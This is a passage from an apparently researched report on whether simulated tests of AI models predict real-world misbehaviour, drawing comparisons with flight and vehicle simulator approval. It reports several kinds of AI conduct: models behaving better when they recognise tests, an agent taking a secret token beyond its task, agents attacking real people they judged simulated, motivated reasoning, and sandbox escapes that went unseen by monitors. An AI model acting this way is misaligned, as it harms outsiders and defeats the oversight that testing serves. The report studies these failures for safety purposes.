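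The direction of a change between models is also easier to predict than the rate itself. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the observed rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Because the simulation underestimated the rate for both models, it still correctly showed a higher rate for GPT-5.4.

The method works best for rates that change by a factor of 1.5, but a developer cannot know before release which rates those will be, so it cannot consider only those cases. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts were right in 16.

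#### No overall gain over the previous rate

The cheapest forecast is that nothing will change. To compare this with the simulation, the researchers scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If the forecast rate is p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, then

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It won in eight of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least 1.5 times, and in only three of the nine where it had changed less. This is partly unavoidable, since a forecast of no change is bound to do well when little changes.

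The average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours. The simulation would have been more accurate than the previous rate overall if its poor forecast for invented facts were excluded. Excluding its good forecast for lying about tools would have left it less accurate by a much larger margin. The result is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is no better than the previous rate, but the data do not support OpenAI's prediction that it would be better.

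The timing of the forecasts also matters. OpenAI registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the observed rates. Afterwards the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, both of which had favoured the simulation. The p-values below give the probability of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if the simulation were really no better:

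| Version of the analysis | Against the previous rate | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI made before the release did not significantly beat either rival. The final p-value for the comparison with hard prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues do not treat the result as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. They published all three versions, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the details.

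#### Finding a new kind of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that model and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. However, this is only one success, the misbehaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew what they hoped to find. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimated rate was less accurate for calculator hacking than for any other misbehaviour, so finding a problem in a simulation does not guarantee a good estimate of how common it will be.

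### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for instance in how a search tool responds. It can also fail because people have started to use the model differently since the old conversations took place. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment, which gives r(5.4→5.4). The total error is then the product of two parts:

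r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The first part compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, simulated and real, so any difference comes mainly from the environment. The second keeps the model and environment the same and changes only the source of the conversations. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast will be 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the true rate, and will look more accurate than it would with either error alone.

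For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses to serve its users. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but only another comparison with real use can confirm that.

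Old conversations may be a more lasting problem. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not have caused all the variation. The researchers now think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

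A chat model mostly writes text, but a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. The result of each use depends on what the files and services contain at that moment. Developers cannot safely give an unreleased model the real tools, because it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model, the tool simulator, write the response that each tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had originally given to GPT-5.4. To make the responses more realistic, they gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

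- the record of the original task, so that it could repeat a real response, including a real failure, when the new model used a tool in the same way
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of earlier tool requests and responses
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

A GPT-5.4 judge was then given a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. The GPT-5.4 judge picked it in 11.6 per cent of cases when the simulator had none of the extra help, and in 49.5 per cent when it had all four kinds.

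This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.4 was both the tool simulator and the judge, and a different judge might notice faults it missed. A simulation can also look convincing and still behave wrongly, as the stall models in older flight simulators did. For a more useful comparison, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks and found that it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real records. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later record at OpenAI.

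OpenAI used the method again for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September. It simulated both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's runs, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages.

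The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but both figures come from simulations, and the report does not give the rate of such actions once employees were using Astra. The simulation was also easier to recognise than the earlier one, since a GPT-5.6 Sol judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 42.6 per cent of cases. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's. This could explain part of its better behaviour, although the gap in behaviour remained in tasks where neither model mentioned a test.

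### Public conversations and outside evidence

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's main experiment because its users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations.

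The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. A model's private reasoning helps a grader to recognise deliberate deception, but outside auditors usually cannot see it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deceptive misbehaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

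A factor of 2.44 is too crude for many decisions, but an auditor could use the method to notice that one company's model lies about its work ten times as often as another's. But WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its conversations came from ChatGPT. Auditors would also need early access to test a model before its release.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a study at the digital bank Nubank, comes closest to independent evidence, though two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. The researchers tested customer-service agents on invented customers played by an AI model, instead of replaying real conversations.

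Researchers compared four versions of an agent that Nubank had already used with real customers, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each version. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but reversed the order of the middle two. The real and simulated failure rates had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated figures would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator ranked the version that did best with real customers as the worst.

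The simulated customers wrote far more than real customers, who wrote no more than 50 words in 89 per cent of conversations, compared with 22 per cent in the simulation. Seven of the bank's experts sorted 50 real and 50 simulated conversations and recognised 35 of the simulated ones. The simulator still ranked the versions fairly well, so it may have reproduced the parts of a conversation that were difficult for the agents.

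Nubank then ran randomized trials on real customers, using two agents chosen with the simulator's help. The first raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points over the agent it replaced. In a later trial, a version with a different underlying model raised it by another 8.8 points. These gains do not directly test the simulator's accuracy. The first new agent also handled a wider range of requests than the old one, and Nubank did not run live trials of the versions the simulator had ranked lower, some of which might have done as well.

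### Rare, severe and new behaviour

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model did something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Even with no such failure in the simulation, the rule of three would only put the rate below about three in a million, which could still mean 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

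The same arithmetic applies to the Astra tests. OpenAI's most severe category is for harmful actions that form part of a wider plan, and the monitor flagged none in 54,218 tasks. Even if the monitor never misses one and the simulation is perfect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000.

The comparison with real use can also miss problems. OpenAI applies the same graders before and after release, so if a grader fails to detect a subtle kind of deception, it will fail both times and the forecast will look accurate. The FAA faces a similar difficulty when it checks a training simulator against a manufacturer's engineering simulator that runs the same model. For several kinds of dishonesty, OpenAI's graders also depend on the tested model's written reasoning to identify its intentions, and future models may write down less of their reasoning.

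Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare failures by choosing riskier conversations and then correcting the estimated failure rate for that choice. This could let researchers measure much rarer failures with the same number of simulated replies, if they know which conversations are risky. It would not help them test abilities that earlier models lacked. If OpenAI gave a model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, its old conversations would contain no requests to move money, so replaying more of them would not show how the model would handle such a request.

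## AI models that recognise or misjudge a simulation

OpenAI replays real conversations partly because models can often recognise ordinary safety tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers will expect better behaviour than users get. Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In July 2026, a model under test acted against real people while stating that they were simulated.

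Researchers separately measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it says that it suspects a test, and whether it acts differently because of that suspicion. A model may be able to recognise a test without ever mentioning it, or may say that it suspects one without changing its behaviour.

### Telling a test from real use

Researchers measure a model's ability to recognise a test by showing it the record of a finished conversation or task and asking whether it came from a test. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 both to produce the records and, in fresh sessions, to classify them. GPT-5.2 classed between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.12 per cent for simulated deployment.

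GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations should look real in format, because everything in them except the last reply is real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compares how well 12 models tell tests from real use. The benchmark comes from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It contains 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answers up to five questions about a record, and the record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The model's result is how often a randomly chosen test scores higher than a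 randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The 12 models got between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

These scores also depend on how researchers ask. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. How test-like a real conversation looked also depended on which model had written it, which accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation. This effect remained when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation with the judging model's own writing. A replayed conversation keeps an older model's replies, so it may still contain traces of that model.

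AISI has shown that a careful simulation can be much harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They reran tasks that AISI staff had given Claude Code, with another model simulating the user and the tools. When Claude models saw a real and a simulated record side by side, the best picked out the simulation 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance.

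The same models did recognise simulations that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. The simulated tools were of the same quality, so the models must have recognised the test from the nature of the task. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for dangerous situations that models rarely meet in real use. They argue that being recognised matters less if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in deployment.

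Removing obvious signs of a test may become less effective as models improve. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain how they recognised tests. The smallest relied almost entirely on format and artificial-looking details. The larger ones also remembered particular benchmarks or reasoned about why someone would ask such a question. All six were far smaller than the leading models, so the trend may change at larger scales.

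### Saying that it is a test

Researchers measure how often a model mentions a test without being asked by having another model search its answers and written reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of such tests and 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It wrote about how its work would be checked in 62 to 76 per cent of alignment tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. In simulated deployment, the rate for every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

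In AISI's sabotage scenarios, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of cases when it reasoned in writing first, compared with 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked, the preview version was slightly better at identifying the tests. Counting only unprompted remarks would therefore have wrongly ranked Sonnet 4.5 as better at recognising tests.

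Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six models wrote with their internal activity. They derived an internal signal from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to a model talking to a real user and the other to a model talking to an evaluator. The signal separated tests from real conversations in every model. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of evaluation awareness, and the signal barely predicted which answers did. Strengthening it made some models mention tests more often. The signal may partly reflect writing style, since benchmark questions and ordinary chat differ in more than purpose.

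Written reasoning may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

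A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down could presumably recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can monitor a model's actions instead of its writing, but AISI found this harder too. In its weakest simulated sandbox, which is meant to confine a model, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that had access only to its actions, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.

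### Acting differently because of it

Recognition distorts a test only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it does not. If it suspects a test in a share q of test runs and a share r of real ones, and nothing else differs, then

rate in tests − rate in real use = (q − r)(a − b)

For example, a model might misbehave in 2 per cent of the runs in which it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the others. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs and 5 per cent of real ones, testers will see misbehaviour in 2.8 per cent of runs and users in 9.6 per cent. Developers can close this gap by making tests realistic enough that the model suspects a test equally often in testing and in real use, or by training it to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test.

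Most published figures concern recognition, because researchers can seldom control what a model suspects and often have to compare the runs in which it voices suspicion with the rest. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) makes this comparison for models that gave advice about robots or controlled simulated ones. In each task, something in the scene made a harmless-sounding instruction harmful, such as a *Salmonella* culture that the model was about to put in the wrong fridge. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where its reasoning suggested it was aware of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others.

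Alt warns that if this pattern holds more generally, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use. But he adds that awareness of the simulation did not appear to affect the results systematically. In one episode DeepSeek noted that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

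The mix of tasks could explain much of the difference. Models voiced suspicion in 19 per cent of the episodes that required a single answer and 6 per cent of those in which they controlled a robot step by step. The downloadable models also acted unsafely far more often in the robot episodes. Suppose a model acted unsafely in 20 per cent of single-answer episodes and 60 per cent of robot episodes, whether or not it voiced suspicion. If single-answer episodes made up 90 per cent of the episodes with suspicion and 60 per cent of those without, the unsafe rates would be 24 per cent with suspicion and 36 per cent without, even though suspicion had no effect.

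A better experiment changes only what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This is much stronger evidence of an effect than the SayDo comparison, but peralice calls the work very tentative. The result comes from one task, and the added line may also have reminded the model to behave, which a model's own suspicion that it is being tested might not do.

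Anthropic has examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that believing it was being tested affected its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, a judge concluded that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The model might have become more careful because it thought someone was watching, or less careful because it thought nobody could be hurt, and these changes would bias a test in opposite directions.

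Li and colleagues point out that a model may also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, in which case a low score would reflect low effort instead of low ability. In their case study, Souly and colleagues found no sabotage of safety research by Claude models or GPT-5, although two of the Claude models often openly refused to help. They warned that their tests could miss a model that sabotaged work only when it was confident nobody would notice.

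### The July 2026 incident

In a hacking exercise, AISI was testing whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block malicious use. On 28 July it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI then found agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

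In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who had no connection with the exercise. In its reasoning, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" and treated them as part of the simulation. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

The mistake was easier to make because much of what the agents encountered really was simulated. AISI had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and it could not monitor the runs live. The exercise was also nearly impossible to solve by legitimate means, which may have led the agents to look for other methods.

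Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In AISI's exercise, by contrast, the model reached its false conclusion about the maintainer on its own.

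#### Answers and actions that disagreed

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for AISI. During a long task, software condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet access, or asked it directly about the situation.

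With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm someone. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions.

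Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than the other models for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed out that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use these assistants. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an invented world, although it was 2026. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on with its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when they reasoned badly, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm it.

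These follow-up experiments were also simulations, so a model that doubted the added information would have been right. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study. Doubt is a less convincing explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model usually accepted the information when asked about it. But a direct question may prompt a model to give the answer the questioner seems to want, so its answers are uncertain evidence of what guided its actions.

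#### One hundred simulated exercises

To find out whether the behaviour was common, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each had permitted targets and gave the model opportunities to attack outsiders. They ran eight models and also counted how often each model stated that its tools were returning invented results:

| Model | Attacks on outsiders that reached the final stage (% of runs) | Stated that tool results were fabricated (% of runs) |
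|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Under 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Under 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Under 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |

Astra was right that the results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it had worked out that nobody would be hurt. If so, its 32 per cent would overstate the danger in real use. But the attacks still broke the limits of the exercise, and a model that allows itself more freedom in a simulation is safe only if it never mistakes the real world for a simulation.

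The low rates for newer Claude models may be misleading in the other direction. These models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models had better values or had recognised what the researchers were looking for. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The problem has since grown. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases, which leaves very few runs that show how it behaves when it does not consider this.

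GPT-5.5's result of zero should be treated with caution for a different reason. Its reasoning for not completing an attack was mostly about practical obstacles, while the newer Claude models' reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. A more capable model that reasoned as GPT-5.5 did might have found a way round the obstacles.

The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that such statements appeared in 0.76 per cent of its staff's real work with a model. A false statement like this can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents because the reasoning made the model's actions look acceptable.

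AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring during each run.

### A surprised pilot and a suspicious model

Pilots always know they are in a simulator, however convincing the cockpit, and they fly as well as they can because they want to pass. In the experiments with unannounced stalls, surprised pilots did worse even though they were still trying to recover the aircraft.

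A model may be unsure whether the people and systems it meets are real, and it can mistake a simulation for reality or reality for a simulation. What it believes may change what it tries to do. It may follow the rules more closely because it suspects that someone is checking, or break them because it thinks nobody can be hurt. It may also try less hard on a test of its abilities.

Pilots know when they are in a simulator, but an examiner can still surprise them with an unannounced failure during a routine flight. This works less well with an AI model. A tester can hide an opportunity for sabotage in an ordinary office task, but the model may recognise the test from the opportunity itself, as the Claude models did in AISI's scenarios.

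The direction of the error is also harder to predict for AI models than for pilots. A pilot who has been told to expect a failure should perform better in the simulator than in flight, so an airline knows which way to correct the result. A test may make an AI model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in use, and the direction may differ between models on the same test.

Greater realism may not settle a model's doubts either. In a few answers, Mythos 5 noted that independent sources agreed with each other and took this as a sign of a very good simulation. If a model reasons like this, consistent detail cannot convince it that a situation is real, whether it is being tested or dealing with real people.

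## Whether the conditions for reliable flight simulation hold in AI testing

Some people who want AI systems tested before release point to aviation as the model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators accept simulator results in place of flight, and aviation's record justifies this.
2. Simulators earned that trust through particular conditions, such as checks against flight data.
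3. Tests of AI systems in simulated environments can meet the same conditions.
4. A pass in such a test should therefore count towards a decision to release the system.

Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, recommends a cautious method called "envelope expansion" in *The Right Stuff for AI*. Test crews begin with the conditions they understand best and move towards the aircraft's limits in small steps. An aircraft's first flight is often just a take-off, a short trip around the airfield and a landing. O'Connor wants developers to set similar limits on where an AI system may operate, and to enforce them in software where possible. He concedes that AI is harder to analyse than any aircraft, but writes that "system complexity is not an impenetrable barrier to understanding."

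*Flight Simulators Are Becoming the AI Proving Ground*, by an engineer who builds Level D simulators at Avion, predicts that an AI pilot will one day "land a crippled airliner in a crosswind 10,000 times in a row" in a simulator, and that someone will take the result to regulators. He thinks the regulators "do not need to trust the neural network", only the simulator.

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous as aviation's because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

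The Avion engineer is right that an examiner does not need to understand a pilot's brain, because the simulator imitates the aircraft and the pilot is real. An AI test likewise imitates the surroundings and runs the real model, so the analogy does not fail just because nobody fully understands neural networks.

But his 10,000 landings would prove less than he suggests. By the rule of three, they would put the failure rate below about one in 3,300. That would be ample for an emergency that strikes one flight in a million, but only if the wind, weight and damage varied realistically between runs. A badly damaged airliner is also likely to be outside the simulator's validated envelope. And an AI pilot that has trained on millions of simulated landings may have learned a technique that works only because of an error in the simulator. A human pilot never gets enough practice to discover such a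 technique by trial and error.

The conclusion should also be stated more narrowly than its supporters tend to state it. A pilot's pass covers only one type of aircraft, and even a very good AI test should likewise count only towards the uses it covered.

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI tests can meet the conditions that make flight simulation reliable. Six of these seem to matter most: known physics and a bounded task, reference data from the real world, a test subject that changes slowly and does not game the test, an independent approver, supervised operation afterwards, and the use of accident reports to correct the simulator.

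### Known physics and a bounded task

Engineers can calculate the forces on an aircraft in normal flight from well-understood equations, and a pilot's examination covers a published list of tasks. Simulators have been weakest where such knowledge was missing. The FAA still sets no numerical tolerances for simulating flight beyond the stall.

No equation predicts what a user will type next or how a stranger will answer an email. Developers get around this by replaying real conversations or having a second AI model play the users and tools. These methods work better for narrow jobs. Nubank's simulated customers only wanted help with their banking, and the simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four agents. Nobody can list all the tasks for a general-purpose model, and O'Connor calls testing every use and abuse "a virtually infinite task". He adds that the same input can produce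 different outputs, so a model may misbehave even in conditions where it has passed before.

The best response is to limit the deployment instead of trying to test everything. An agent that can only look up balances and block lost cards has few ways to do harm, and testers can try each of them many times. The developer could then add one tool at a time and test again after each addition, as O'Connor's flight testers do when they extend speed and altitude in steps.

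This would deprive developers of much of what makes general models valuable. The limits would also have to be technical, because an instruction in words is much easier to overstep. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, several models attacked outsiders even though the exercises specified the permitted targets.

### Reference data from reality

The nearest AI equivalent of a simulator's qualification test guide is OpenAI's comparison of forecast and observed rates of misbehaviour. About half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate. A regulator that used that factor as its tolerance would have failed the other half. The FAA's tolerance for a steady climb is far stricter, at about 5 per cent.

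A single tolerance would make little sense for AI, however. Misjudging how often a model asks for needless confirmation by a factor of two hardly matters, but the same error in how often it leaks passwords could change the decision. The FAA also varies its requirements with the purpose of the training. AI testing has no outside body to decide which errors matter. OpenAI chose what to measure and how to grade it, and published no error limit above which it would reject its own simulation.

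New abilities have no reference data, since no earlier model has used them with real people. Aviation has the same problem with new aircraft types, and the FAA handles it by giving their simulators interim approval. An AI developer could similarly approve a new ability provisionally, restrict it to a small group of users, and repeat the simulation once records of their use were available. This would work for common, minor failures, but not for catastrophes, because collecting reference data on a catastrophe would require letting one happen.

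### How car makers have to prove their simulations

Regulators have already extended simulator approval from human operators to machines for self-driving cars. The driving software is tested on simulated roads, and the car maker must show that its simulation is credible before the results can count.

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. A manufacturer that uses simulation under this rule must state what the tool is for, show that it is valid for the scenarios it simulates, and compare its results with physical tests. For example, if the scenario is another car cutting in 20 metres ahead, the manufacturer would stage it on a track and in the simulation, then compare when the system braked, how hard, and how much room was left.

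The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has applied since 2022 to the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. It sets out five properties that make a simulation credible. AI developers could answer similar questions:

| Property | What the car maker has to show | What an AI developer might show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can represent, and its limits | Which users, tools and attacks the environment can represent |
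| Accuracy | How closely its results match real data | How closely simulated rates of misbehaviour match rates in use |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound | That simulated tools respond properly and graders count correctly |
| Usability | That the people running it have the right training and experience | That testers can tell a fault in the environment from a fault in the model |
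| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the vehicle and the roads it will use | That it suits the uses planned at release |

The UN's guidelines for approving automated vehicles combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. The UN forum for vehicle rules planned to extend this approach in a global regulation on automated driving, which it scheduled for adoption in June 2026.

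Self-driving cars are easier to test in simulation than chatbots because engineers understand how tyres and brakes behave, and a maker can seek approval for particular roads and conditions. But other road users are people, who are as hard to simulate as customers. Developers often replay recorded traffic, but a recorded driver cannot react when the simulated car does something new. OpenAI's replayed conversations have the same weakness.

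The rules are still useful to AI regulators because they require the carmaker to validate the simulation separately from the car. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but no authority has to approve the test environment before a model's release.

### A test subject that changes slowly and does not game the test

An airliner type stays in service for decades, so engineers have time to collect data and correct its simulators. OpenAI's comparison covered four ChatGPT models used within an eight-month period, and GPT-6 Astra followed about six months later. By the time researchers have compared a forecast with real use, the developer may have replaced the model.

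Tests also become too easy as AI models improve, whereas an engine failure on take-off is about as hard for each new class of pilots as it was for the last. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need harder ones. The limitations that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists for its own assessment include sudden changes in capability or behaviour as models grow.

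An unchanged model is in some ways a better test subject than a pilot, because it does not tire or forget and testers can run thousands of copies at once. Its test results should remain valid while its instructions, tools and users stay the same. Developers change these often, so a regulator could approve one exact configuration and let the approval lapse after a significant change, much as a simulator loses its approval if its sponsor moves it. Testers can replay conversations automatically, so frequent retesting need not be slow.

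As another remedy, METR favours assessing the company regularly instead of each model once at release. METR (2026) calls this "much more promising" for risks from misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour the developer did not intend. It tried the approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such an assessment is more like the FAA's oversight of an airline's whole training programme than its approval of one simulator.

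Gaming the test is the harder problem. Pilots can prepare for a check, but they cannot perform beyond their ability. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. Volkswagen deceived regulators in this way by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only while it was under way. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, and the EU now requires road tests as well. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately, so investigators could find it in the software. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and its developers may be unable to find the cause.

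Developers can at least check whether their methods would catch such a model by training one with a hidden fault and asking people who do not know what the fault is to find it. Anthropic relies partly on experience with training designed to be adversarial in its risk report, and concludes only that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in the models the report covers. This caution is appropriate because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

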